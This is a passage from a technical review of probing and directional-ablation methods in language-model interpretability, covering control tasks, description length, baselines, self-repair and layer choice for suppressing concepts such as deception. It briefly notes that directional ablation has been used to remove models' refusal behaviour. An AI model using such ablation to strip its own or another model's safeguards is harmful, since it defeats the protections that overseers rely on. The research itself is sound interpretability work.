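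The original control task needs a label for each word, but concepts such as deception usually belong to a whole text. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that the control doesn't fit its setting because its probes can't succeed by memorising each word's label.

A common substitute is to give each text a random label. *To See or To Please* (2026) did this at every layer of three models that process images and text. Accuracy stayed at chance, never above 53%, whereas probes for the real distinction reached at least 99% at their best layer. Jiang shuffled whole sequences of labels between examples and also found control scores at the baseline, with no pattern across layers.

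These results make leaks between training and test data unlikely, but they are weak evidence about whether a probe can memorise more easily from one layer than from another. Nothing predicts a random label for a new text, so the held-out score will be near chance at every layer, however much the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang's control can detect differences between layers because the same words recur in the test data.

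A control for whole texts needs a shortcut that recurs in the same way, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, the paper also trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which leaves only position informative. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

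### Description length

Two layers can give equally accurate probes even if one probe needs far more training data than the other. Voita and Titov (2020) measure this difference in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe.

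The simpler of their two methods avoids sending the probe directly. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger batches until the dataset is complete. A label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it, so a label predicted with 50% confidence costs one bit and one predicted with 99% confidence costs about 0.014. With K possible labels and a first batch of t₁ examples,

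description length = t₁ log₂ K + total of −log₂ p over all later labels

A layer has a short description length if a probe can learn the concept there from few examples. The other method explicitly counts the probe's weights in the description length, and it gave similar results.

On the same part-of-speech task, with a small neural network as the probe and the bits for its weights counted explicitly, the description length was 85 kilobits for ELMo's layer 1 and 103 for layer 2. Their accuracies were 97.5% and 97.3%, but ranking the layers by accuracy from a single training run could have given either order. With one random seed, layer 1 was more accurate, at 97.48% to 97.31%, and with another, layer 2 was, at 97.48% to 97.38%. The description lengths stayed well apart across all five seeds.

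Description length also gave the correct ranking in a case where accuracy reversed it. On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random labels took 267 kilobits to encode and the real ones 163, because the probe had to learn the random labels word by word.

So selectivity favours layer 2, while description length favours layer 1. They may disagree because word identity is easier to read at layer 1, though neither paper tests this. Word identity is a clue to a word's part of speech, so easier access to it makes the labels quicker to learn, which shortens the description. It also makes the control task easier, which lowers selectivity.

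### Baselines from the embeddings and from untrained models

A later layer may score worse only because it has dropped something that the embeddings already provide. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, separate this loss from what the layer adds. The usual comparison fits one probe to the layer and another to the embeddings, and subtracts the scores. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the layer would score below the embeddings, although it supplies exactly what they lack. Conditional probing gives the probe both:

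what the layer adds = score(embedding and layer together) − score(embedding alone)

On ELMo, the usual subtraction gave layer 1 an advantage of 0.04 bits on parts of speech, and conditional probing halved it to 0.02. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, the usual comparison showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers, but the information not already in the embeddings persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning made no difference for sentiment or for the names of people and places. The correction therefore matters most when much of the answer can be predicted from single words and the later layers retain less information about those words.

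The measurements of ELMo on parts of speech now look like this, although they come from three papers that used different probes and data:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity of a linear probe | 26.0 points | 31.4 points | 2 |
| Description length (lower is better) | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | 1 |
| Usable information minus that of the embeddings | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 1 |
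| Usable information added to the embeddings | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | 1 |

For a probe that reads only the last token, that token's embedding is a poor baseline. If every text ends in the same token, the embedding is constant and conditioning on it has no effect. The average embedding of the whole text is a fairer baseline, as is a classifier that uses only word counts. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires some of its probes for moral content to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 percentage points. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has trained on test questions, calls for the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences, and a random-label control.

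*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a ceiling, the best prediction possible from the full input. The floor and ceiling are the same for every layer, so they don't change which layer wins, but they help readers judge the size of the gap between layers. For example, if the floor is 0.78 and the ceiling is 0.88, the gap between a layer that scores 0.80 and one that scores 0.85 is half of the available range.

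An untrained model is another useful baseline because any effect of depth in it can't be due to learning. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy still rose from 91.3% on the embeddings to 95.7% on layer 1, because even random weights mix in information from neighbouring words. Layers 1 and 2 had the same accuracy and the same codelength, 273 kilobits. In the trained model, their codelengths were 209 and 252 kilobits, so the difference between the two layers came from training.

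Random layers don't always leave the score unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares pretrained models with versions that have random layers on top of the original embeddings. On a test of spatial information, passing the embeddings through random layers made a linear probe worse, and the share of variance it predicted fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers slightly improved on this baseline. Comparing the trained model's last layer only with its embeddings would have missed how much the trained layers helped preserve the information, so a study should compute the untrained baseline separately at each depth.

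He et al. combine several of these checks by comparing each probe with probes on the untrained model, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. These baselines measure how much the architecture, the wording and the classifier could achieve without anything the model has learned.

### Scale and geometry

Two layers can contain the same usable information and still give different probe scores because their activations differ in scale. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so activation vectors usually get longer with depth. If the outputs were equally long and roughly orthogonal, their sum after 16 layers would be about four times as long as after one.

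The scale of a layer's activations matters for logistic regression because most software adds a penalty, λ‖w‖², that discourages large weights. Suppose layer B's activations are exactly ten times layer A's. A probe at B can make the same predictions as a probe at A with weights one-tenth the size, so its penalty is one-hundredth as large. The same setting of λ is therefore a hundred times weaker at B. This raises the held-out score if the probe at A was too constrained, and lowers it if that probe was already overfitting.

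Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem if training stops early. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* trains its probes without a penalty, using 50 passes through the data and the same learning rate at every layer. When activations are larger, the same change in the weights changes the probe's output more, so the probe may get closer to its best fit in those 50 passes. *To See or To Please* avoids most of this by standardising every dimension of each layer's activations to mean zero and variance one before fitting the probe.

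An overall change of scale doesn't affect the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe, but a few dominant dimensions do. Suppose one dimension encodes the concept, with class averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 1, and another is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of 50. With 100 texts per class, the class averages in the unrelated dimension will typically differ by about 7 by chance. The difference-of-means direction then points mostly along that dimension, and its AUROC is close to 0.5, though the concept's own dimension would give 0.92. If such dimensions grow with depth, a difference-of-means probe can get worse at later layers while the concept stays just as readable to a better-fitted probe.

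Normalisation inside the model may also affect how easily a probe reads a layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* suggests a fixed reading point for language models, a normalised activation at 60% of the depth. Probing there improved performance in a majority of evaluations, although normalising a vector can't add information. The paper found that choosing the layer and the reading point together improved performance substantially more than choosing only the best layer of the residual stream.

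Standardising leaves the correlations between dimensions in place, and these can help even an unfitted direction. One test used the standardised difference between Llama-2-7B-chat's activations on two short scenarios to predict which scenario was more pleasant. Logistic regression was right about 83% of the time. In the later layers, random directions were right about 60% of the time on average, after each was oriented towards the more pleasant scenario.

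A score of 60% is high for a random direction. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one. If the variation within each class were spread evenly over all the dimensions and the best direction scored 83%, a random one would score about 50.5%. The higher score suggests that the variation is concentrated in far fewer dimensions and that pleasantness is closely tied to them. Almost any direction at such a layer does better than guessing, so part of a probe's advantage over one from an earlier layer may have nothing to do with how well the researcher chose its direction. Scoring a set of random directions at both layers would show how large that part is.

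## Why does removing a direction at a later layer look more effective?

Researchers can judge an ablation by how much separation between the two classes remains at the model's last layer. An ablation at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which the model can rebuild that separation, so it can score better even if its direction is no better. There is good evidence that models partly compensate for ablations, but most of it comes from removing whole components rather than single directions. It is still unclear how much of a later ablation's advantage comes from leaving the model fewer layers to compensate.

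### Directional ablation, step by step

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the average activation is m₊ = (4, 3) for deceptive replies and m₋ = (1, −1) for honest ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the difference-of-means direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). Directional ablation replaces each activation h with h − (h · u) u.

For the deceptive average, h · u = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The ablation subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84) and leaves (1.12, −0.84). For the honest average, h · u = −0.2, and the ablation also leaves (1.12, −0.84). The two averages coincide after ablation in any number of dimensions, because the difference between them lies entirely along u.

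Ablating u reduces the separation score at this layer to zero for any concept, so Henry measures the effect at the last layer instead. His measure is the retained percentage, the share of the original separation that is left. He finds u from the activations at the final token but ablates it at every token position.

Henry credits the operation to Arditi and colleagues (2024), who used it to stop models from refusing requests. They applied it at every layer so that the model couldn't write the concept back along the same direction. Henry applies it only at chosen layers, so the number of later layers that could write the concept back matters.

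### What the remaining layers can do

Removing the exact difference-of-means direction makes the class averages equal at the ablated layer, so later layers must have produced any separation between the averages at the end. They can produce it from differences between the classes that don't affect the averages, such as the XOR pattern described earlier, because the ablation leaves these intact. Other tokens may also encode the concept along other directions, and attention can then copy it to the final token.

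As a made-up example, suppose each remaining layer restores 10% of whatever separation is still missing. With k layers remaining,

retained percentage = 100 × (1 − 0.9^k)

This gives 10% with one layer remaining, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen. Later ablations look far more effective, although the directions are equally good by construction.

Real models may not behave this way. Later layers might use the deleted component to further increase the difference between the classes, in which case an early ablation would do more damage than a late one. Determining which effect is larger requires measurement.

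### Evidence for self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward part with its output on a different prompt. They measured how much this changed the score of the model's most likely next token.

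For most prompts and layers, removing a part lowered the top token's score by less than that part had directly contributed. The drop should have been at least as large as the direct contribution, and perhaps larger, because later parts lose some of their input. In one example, removing the attention output at layer 18 made the attention output at layer 20 contribute more than usual. Late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost contribution. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing such self-repair.

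The Chinchilla results support part of the argument about depth. Ablations at very late layers had few layers after them that could respond. But the response closely tracked the size of the removed contribution only at intermediate layers, peaking at layer 23, and not at early ones. Repair therefore doesn't just increase with the number of remaining layers, unlike in the made-up example. McGrath and colleagues also removed whole components and measured a token's score. They list as an open question whether the same thing happens to features, which are closer to what a probe's direction represents.

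In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) as further evidence of self-repair in attention layers. Patrawala and colleagues' own experiments show that a response can begin in the next layer. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they removed the previous layer's contribution from the input, the next layer's output pointed partly towards the missing contribution instead, most strongly in the earlier layers. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it doesn't meet in normal use, and that this compensation may be separate from the corrections layers ordinarily make.

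Patrawala and colleagues also approximated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. If a layer responds to a change Δ by adding λΔ, the change after the layer is (1 + λ)Δ. With λ = −0.3, 70% of the change remains. In Llama 3.1 8B, λ was negative for about 3,000 of the 4,096 directions into which they decomposed the input. Deleting a concept's component also changes the input, so the next layer might partly undo the deletion. But the deletion may be too large for the approximation to hold, and they did not test directions from concept probes.

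### The deepest site usually suppresses most

Henry compared sites, the layers at which he ablates a direction, within the same model and concept. The separation score often has several local peaks, and he divides the model into segments, one around each peak. Each segment's site is its handoff layer, or the model's last layer if the segment ends there. He tested every combination of sites in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, which gave 42 cells with more than one segment.

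| Model | Layers | Cells | Deepest site suppressed most | All sites together beat the best single site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 16 | 14 | 13 |

Removing the direction at the deepest site gave the strongest suppression in 40 of the 42 cells. Each cell has at least two sites, so a random choice would pick the deepest one in at most 21 cells on average. Henry acknowledges that depth alone predicts this pattern. He ran a depth-matched control for his comparison of peak and handoff layers, but not for this one, so we can't tell from this result whether the deepest sites have any advantage besides depth.

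Self-repair by the next layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find their correction mechanism in GPT-2, yet removing a direction at the deepest site appeared most effective in every GPT-2 XL condition.

The deepest site also has an advantage that comes from how Henry defines his directions. For an earlier segment, he takes the direction from the segment's last layer and ablates it one layer later. For the final segment, both steps use the model's last layer. If c is the cosine similarity between the ablated direction and the actual difference between the class averages at the site, the share of the distance that survives there is

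√(1 − c²)

Across all his models, the directions at successive layers had an average cosine of 0.828 at sites before the last layer. Removing a direction with that cosine leaves about 56% of the distance in place before any later layer has run, and even a cosine of 0.97 leaves 24%. The earlier sites therefore have a slightly outdated direction as well as more layers after them.

By the same formula, ablating the last layer's own direction at the last layer should remove all the separation, but it never came close to doing so in Henry's tests. The mismatch Jiang found in the GPT-NeoX family, which includes Pythia, may be one reason. If the direction comes from the rescaled version of the last layer and the ablation acts on the version before rescaling, the two won't match exactly.

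Outdated directions could also explain the last column of the table. An early ablation changes the activations at later sites, so the directions stored for those sites may no longer fit. Henry suggests this may be why ablating everything did worse than the best single site in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. He can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B behaved differently. In 37 of the 42 cells, ablating only the earlier sites still reduced the separation at the deepest one.

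Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, also compared a concept's separation at its last peak with its separation at the last layer, without any ablation, across 476 cells from 28 models. Separation decayed more when more layers remained after the peak, with a correlation of −0.265, so remaining depth accounts for about 7% of the variation in decay. The cells aren't independent, because each model contributes 17 of them, so Henry puts more weight on the size of the correlation than on its very small p-value.

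This analysis shows that separation at the last layer depends on how many layers remain after the removal, but it isn't evidence of repair. If anything, it shows that later layers weaken the concept. The retained percentage partly corrects for ordinary decay because it compares the ablated and intact models at the same layer.

The same paper describes suppression in Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models as "layer-invariant" once the concept has formed. That is hard to reconcile with the deepest site performing best in all 26 cells in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, unless the differences between sites were small.

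### The random-direction control

To test whether deleting any direction would disturb a model enough to reduce separation, Henry drew ten random directions for each cell and ablated them one at a time at the handoff layer. Ablating the concept's own direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for the random directions. The concept's direction reduced separation more than any of the ten random ones in all 472 cells, from 29 models.

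The average of 66.3% is slightly too high for the full set of cells, because Henry left out 21 cells in which ablating the concept's direction didn't reduce separation. Counting those as zero would lower the average to about 63.5%, but the difference from the random directions would still be very large.

A random direction is a weak control because activations may hardly vary along it. Jiang, who measured accuracy on a task rather than separation, used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. In 32 cells, removing one of these never reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by more than 0.4%. So where removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy substantially, the amount of variation removed doesn't explain the drop.

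Neither control tests the effect of depth, because each compares two directions at the same layer. Suppose removing the concept's direction reduces separation by 50% at layer 14 and by 70% at layer 22, while removing random directions reduces it by 0.07% at both. Subtracting the random result at each layer still leaves a gap of 20 percentage points. That gap could arise because the direction found at layer 22 is better or because fewer layers follow layer 22.

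The ratio between the two reductions, whose median across Henry's cells was about 2,552, is also misleading because it depends on the model's width, the number of dimensions d in its activations. The squared coordinates of a random direction of length one add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. Its squared overlap with the concept's direction therefore also averages 1/d, and the effect of a random ablation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d as the width grows.

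In Henry's models, 1/d ranges from 0.195% at 512 dimensions to 0.020% at 5,120. If removing a concept direction reduced separation by 66.3% in both the narrowest and widest models, dividing that reduction by 1/d would give a ratio of about 340 in the narrowest and 3,400 in the widest. Henry's data follow this pattern closely, with the ratio roughly doubling whenever the width doubles. He therefore doesn't treat the ratio as a measure of effect size. A better test is whether removing the concept direction reduces separation more than removing any of the ten random directions, because that comparison doesn't depend on width in this way.

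### When ablation increases separation

In the smallest GPT-2 model, ablation at the handoff layers increased separation for 12 of the 17 concepts, so their retained percentages were above 100. The same happened for 10 concepts in GPT-2 Medium and for none in Henry's other 27 models.

The separation score can rise even when the class averages move closer together, because it is the distance between the averages divided by the spread within the classes. If an ablation reduces the distance from 2.0 to 1.8 and the spread from 1.0 to 0.6, the score rises from 2.0 to 3.0, and the retained percentage is 150. It is unknown whether this happens in GPT-2.

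Henry suggests that the ablation interferes with how the model prepares its output, since the handoff layer in the smallest GPT-2 is often the last of its 12 layers. The number of layers can't fully explain the problem, because Pythia-160M and OPT-125M also have 12 and don't show it. He therefore attributes the problem to the GPT-2 family. But GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, which he also tested, aren't affected, so belonging to that family isn't enough to cause it either.

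For these two models, a lower retained percentage isn't evidence of a better probe. Including them can also distort an average, because a retained percentage has no upper limit but can't fall below zero.

### Does strong suppression mean the model needs the direction?

Jiang's result from refitting the bracket probe after an ablation was typical. In 58 of 60 runs on small models, a refitted probe's accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original, so he argues that ablating a single direction can't show whether a model needs the concept.

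His argument is about trained probes and doesn't carry over unchanged to difference-of-means directions. In his toy case, h = (y, y), a trained probe may use only the first copy of y. The difference-of-means direction is (1, 1)/√2, and removing it deletes both copies. More generally, removing the difference-of-means direction makes the two class averages equal, so every linear score has the same average in both classes. If the classes are equally common, a logistic-regression probe then can't achieve a lower log loss than predicting 50% every time.

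This guarantee covers only the ablated layer and token position, and only texts whose averages match exactly. On new texts, the effect of ablation depends on how accurately the researcher estimated the direction. Henry reports that removing one difference-of-means direction reduced the decodability of concepts on held-out texts from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2, but decodability stayed at about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B. Estimates of the direction from two halves of the data agreed much less well in Gemma-2-2B than in seven other models, so the ablation probably missed much of the difference between the classes.

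Removing more directions can change the conclusion. Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats on what is left until no linear probe beats chance or the procedure reaches a set limit. Two of his tasks involved tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones and tracking a series of rearrangements of three objects. Removing one direction eliminated at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy on these tasks. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cells, whereas removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%. A small effect from removing a single direction is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

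Jiang's results also show that late ablations don't always do the most damage. He fine-tuned three pretrained models to track how deeply brackets nest, ablated one probe direction at each layer, and measured accuracy on the task. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, the last layer (counting from zero). Ablation did the most damage at layer 7, where it lowered task accuracy by 30.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for a random direction. In Pythia-410M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 22 and damage at layer 9. In Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture, they peaked at layers 23 and 19. The size of the damage varied widely between training runs, but in all three models it peaked at an earlier layer than probe accuracy. The advantage of late layers in Henry's tests may therefore depend on measuring success by separation at the last layer.

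## How does the peak layer compare with later layers?

Removing a concept's direction just past the peaks of the separation score usually suppresses the concept more than removing it at the peaks (in 69% of cells in the largest test). When probes are only used to read the concept, tests have found no clear difference between the two layers, but most of the probes were already so accurate that a better layer could hardly have improved them. Neither comparison controls for depth.

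### The case for the peak

The separation score at layer l is

S(l) = ‖m₊ − m₋‖ / √(½ (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the class averages at that layer, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices within each class. The trace (tr) of a covariance matrix is the sum of the variances over all dimensions, so the denominator is roughly the distance between a typical text and its own class average. For the concept of credibility in GPT-2 XL, the highest score Henry found was 1.17, at layer 45 of 48 (counting from zero), which means the class averages there are slightly further apart than a typical text is from its own average.

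Henry describes the peak layer as the conventional "best layer" of interpretability research. It's convenient because the score needs no trained classifier and doesn't change if every activation becomes ten times larger, so the growth of activations with depth doesn't by itself favour later layers. Using the peak also lets the layer vary by concept, which a fixed relative depth can't do. The main peaks of seven concepts in GPT-2 XL ranged from layer 13 to layer 45.

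There is a statistical argument for the peak too. Suppose a researcher estimates the difference between the class averages from n contrastive pairs, and then does so again from n new pairs. Both estimates contain the true difference, but each has its own sampling error. If the texts are independent, the cosine similarity between the two estimates is about

1 / (1 + 2 / (n S²))

With 125 pairs, the predicted agreement is 0.97 when S is 0.72 but only 0.71 when S is 0.2. A difference-of-means direction should therefore be most reliable at the peak layer. Real agreement may be higher than these figures because the two texts in a pair usually share a topic, which can reduce the error.

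A linear probe isn't always most accurate at the peak layer. Suppose two layers both have class averages 2 apart and a total variance of 1 within each class, so S is 2 at both. At one layer, all the variance lies along the concept's direction, and a probe has an AUROC of about 0.92. At the other, the standard deviation along that direction is 0.1 and the rest of the variance lies in other directions, so a probe makes almost no errors. S is the same at both layers because it ignores the direction of the spread, a limit Henry acknowledges. In real models, a few dimensions unrelated to the concept can account for most of the spread.

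### Cutting the curve into segments

In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the curve of S against depth for temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12. Selecting only the highest point would leave out layer 4.

Henry's procedure first finds local peaks that stand out from the surrounding curve by at least 0.5% of the highest score and are at least two layers apart. It then cuts the curve at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks, but merges two segments if the dip between them is shallower than 3% of the highest score. The first segment starts at the model's first layer and the last segment ends at its last layer, so every layer belongs to exactly one segment.

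Here is an invented ten-layer model:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The peaks are at layers 2 and 7, with the low point between them at layer 4. The segments are therefore layers 0 to 4 and layers 5 to 9.

Across the 493 cells in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry found 1,091 segments, an average of 2.21 per cell. Of these cells, 113 had one segment, 225 had two and 155 had three or more. These counts depend on the settings. In GPT-2 XL, lowering the threshold for a peak from 10% to 0.5% raised the number of segments across seven concepts from 7 to 10. The settings are software defaults, and he hasn't checked them against known boundaries or reported how his results change with them.

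### Does the direction keep turning?

The separation score measures how far apart the classes are but not the direction in which they differ. Henry argues against the peak because this direction is still changing there. He measures the absolute cosine similarity between the difference-of-means directions at the first and last layers of each segment. A value of 1 means the direction hasn't turned, and 0 means the two directions are at right angles.

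The mean cosine over 493 cells was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cells and below 0.1 in 15.4%. The direction turned substantially in every model, with mean cosines ranging from 0.103 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Sampling error alone would make the two directions differ somewhat. To estimate how much, Henry split the contrastive pairs for each concept in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models from six families, the directions from the two halves had a mean cosine of 0.970, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees. Each half has only 125 pairs, so directions computed from all 250 should be more reliable.

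However, he measured this agreement at the peak, where the formula above predicts it will be highest. The comparison that produced 0.285 uses the first layer of each segment, where the classes are closer together and the direction is noisier. Nobody has measured the agreement there. If the true direction were the same at both layers and their errors were independent, the expected cosine would be the square root of the product of the two layers' split-half agreements. With an agreement of 0.970 at the last layer, the agreement at the first layer would have to be about 0.08 to give a cosine of 0.285.

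That seems too low to explain the average, though it could explain some individual segments, because every cell's first segment starts at the model's first layer, where there can be almost no separation. The data therefore support substantial turning, but the gap between 0.285 and 0.970 probably exaggerates it.

The mean cosine also depends on how the procedure divides the curve into segments. Wider segments have lower cosines (the correlation is −0.53) because the direction has more layers in which to turn, so different settings would change the mean even if the models stayed the same. Weighting all segments equally, instead of averaging within each cell first, raises it to 0.342. A better measure is the largest turn between two neighbouring layers in a segment, which has almost no correlation with width (−0.07). This turn, measured as one minus the cosine, averaged 0.380, so a single layer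 can change the direction considerably.

Because the direction at each layer is calculated separately, the model could be replacing one representation of the concept with another rather than turning a single one. In 34 cells with more than one peak, the average cosine between the directions at a shallow and a deep peak ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Henry leaves open whether these are two representations or one that changes gradually.

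A probe built and used at the peak layer has the right direction for that layer, even if the direction is different five layers later. This difference becomes a problem when someone applies the probe at another layer, or removes the direction at one layer and measures the result at another, as ablation tests do.

### Gemma-2 and the number of pairs

Split-half agreement in Gemma-2-2B was only 0.760. The model does represent the concepts, since probes trained on half of the pairs had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.999 on the other half. But 250 pairs aren't enough to find a reliable difference-of-means direction in this model.

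Henry attributes this to how widely the model spreads the differences between the two members of a pair. They effectively occupy 20 to 78 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3 to 14 in other families. That leaves more room for sampling error relative to the average difference. He fits the agreement between two estimates from n pairs each with

agreement = 1 / (1 + c / n)

This is the earlier formula with a fitted constant, c, in place of 2/S². The median c was about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for a GPT-2 model. An agreement of 0.95 requires n = 19c, or about 930 pairs for Gemma-2-2B and 63 for the GPT-2 model. The slowest concepts, including deception, would need between 1,272 and 1,486 pairs. These pair counts are extrapolations, and a separate pilot gave a higher c of 81, which would require more pairs.

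The choice of layer was also unstable in Gemma-2-2B. When Henry ran his layer-selection rule on each half of the data, the two halves gave the same layer for only 3 of 16 concepts. In the seven other models, the halves agreed on 6 to 14 of 17 concepts. He therefore treats his Gemma-2 results as uninformative, rather than as evidence that the family works differently. He didn't measure split-half agreement in Gemma-2-9B, so the case for setting aside its results is weaker. He recommends running the split-half check before using the method on any new model.

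### What the handoff layer is

If the direction is still changing at the peak, it might be better to wait until it settles. Henry's candidate is the handoff layer. In a model with N layers numbered from 0 to N − 1, it is

handoff layer = min(last layer of the segment + 1, N − 1)

In the ten-layer example, the first segment ends at layer 4, so its handoff layer is 5. The second ends at layer 9. There is no layer 10, so its handoff layer is also 9.

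This formula doesn't measure whether the direction has stopped turning. Earlier versions of the paper described a test for that, with a threshold of 0.05 on the turn between neighbouring layers, but the software never included it. Henry says correcting the description changed none of his results, because they all came from the segment boundaries.

The boundaries are low points in separation, and there is little reason to assume that the direction settles at them. Henry reports that a check in his companion validation paper found no reliable match between these low points and the layers where directions turn. A handoff layer before the last segment also comes just after a low point, where the classes are relatively close together. In the example, S is 0.9 at the first peak and 0.7 at its handoff layer.

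The direction does seem to turn more slowly at the boundary. For boundaries before the model's last layer, the mean cosine of 0.828 mentioned earlier is a turn of 0.172. The average turn per layer inside segments is 0.295, although that figure also includes segments that run to the last layer. But only about half of the boundary cosines exceed 0.85, and Henry didn't compare the direction at the boundary with the direction at the last layer. In the second version of his paper, he withdraws the claim that the direction stays stable through the remaining layers.

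Of the 1,091 segments, 493 (45.2%) end at the model's last layer, one in each cell. In these, a direction is compared with itself, so the cosine is always 1. Including them raises the mean cosine from 0.828 to 0.906, but they provide no evidence of stability.

### Ablating at the peak or at the handoff layer

Henry's main test compares two sets of ablations in each cell, both with one site per segment. The first set is applied at each segment's peak layer and removes the direction computed there. The second set is applied at the handoff layers and removes the direction from the last layer of each segment. In the ten-layer example, he would ablate layers 2 and 7 together in one run and layers 5 and 9 together in another. He then compares the retained percentages at the model's last layer.

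By design, the handoff set always includes the model's last layer, which is also where the result is measured. In the 113 cells with a single segment, the last layer is the only handoff site, so the test compares the peak layer with the last layer.

The handoff layers suppressed separation more in 341 of 493 cells, or 69.2%. Without the two Gemma-2 models, the figure is 326 of 459, or 71.0%. The result also holds when Henry leaves out the three concepts for which human raters found many of the contrastive pairs flawed. In those pairs, the supposedly neutral text often expressed the opposite of the concept. The remaining 14 concepts give 281 of 406, again 69.2%.

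In Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, the handoff layers won for all 17 concepts. In the two smaller GPT-2 models, they won for only one. Henry tested the results by model because results for different concepts in the same model aren't independent. The handoff layers won for most concepts in 21 of the 29 models. He also used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the models by how far their win rates are from 50% and adds up the ranks of those above it. The total was 356 out of a possible 435, compared with about 218 expected if neither choice were better. The one-sided p-value was 0.00134.

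So the advantage over the peak is unlikely to be due to chance, at least for models like these. The similar figure in his companion paper, 304 of 442, isn't a replication because it comes from the same stored results for 26 of the same models.

The size of the difference is available for 391 cells from 23 of the models:

| Better site | Cells | Retained after handoff ablation | Retained after peak ablation | Difference |
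|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 259 | 32.8% | 53.2% | 20.4 points |
| Peak | 132 | 61.8% | 44.9% | 16.9 points |

Weighted by number of cells, the rows average 42.6% retained after handoff ablation and 50.4% after peak ablation, a net advantage of 7.8 points for the handoff layer. This is much smaller than the typical gain or loss in an individual cell. Always switching from the peak to the handoff layer would give worse results in about a third of cells, often by a lot.

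The peak results differ by only 8 points between the two rows, while the handoff results differ by 29. Whether the handoff layers do better therefore depends mostly on how well ablation works there, and less on how poorly it works at the peak. Some of the poor handoff results come from the smallest GPT-2 model, in which ablation often increased separation.

### Model size and attention type

The handoff layers' win rate shows no clear trend with model size. They won in 47% of cells in models with under 500 million parameters, 80% in models with 500 million to 3 billion, and 72% in larger ones. Across all 29 models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.34 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

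The rates for the small models vary widely around their average. They were 6% in both GPT-2 models, 29% in Pythia-160M and 41% in Pythia-70M, but 76% in OPT-350M, 82% in OPT-125M and 88% in Pythia-410M. The number of layers doesn't explain this variation, because the rates in the three 12-layer models range from 6% to 82%.

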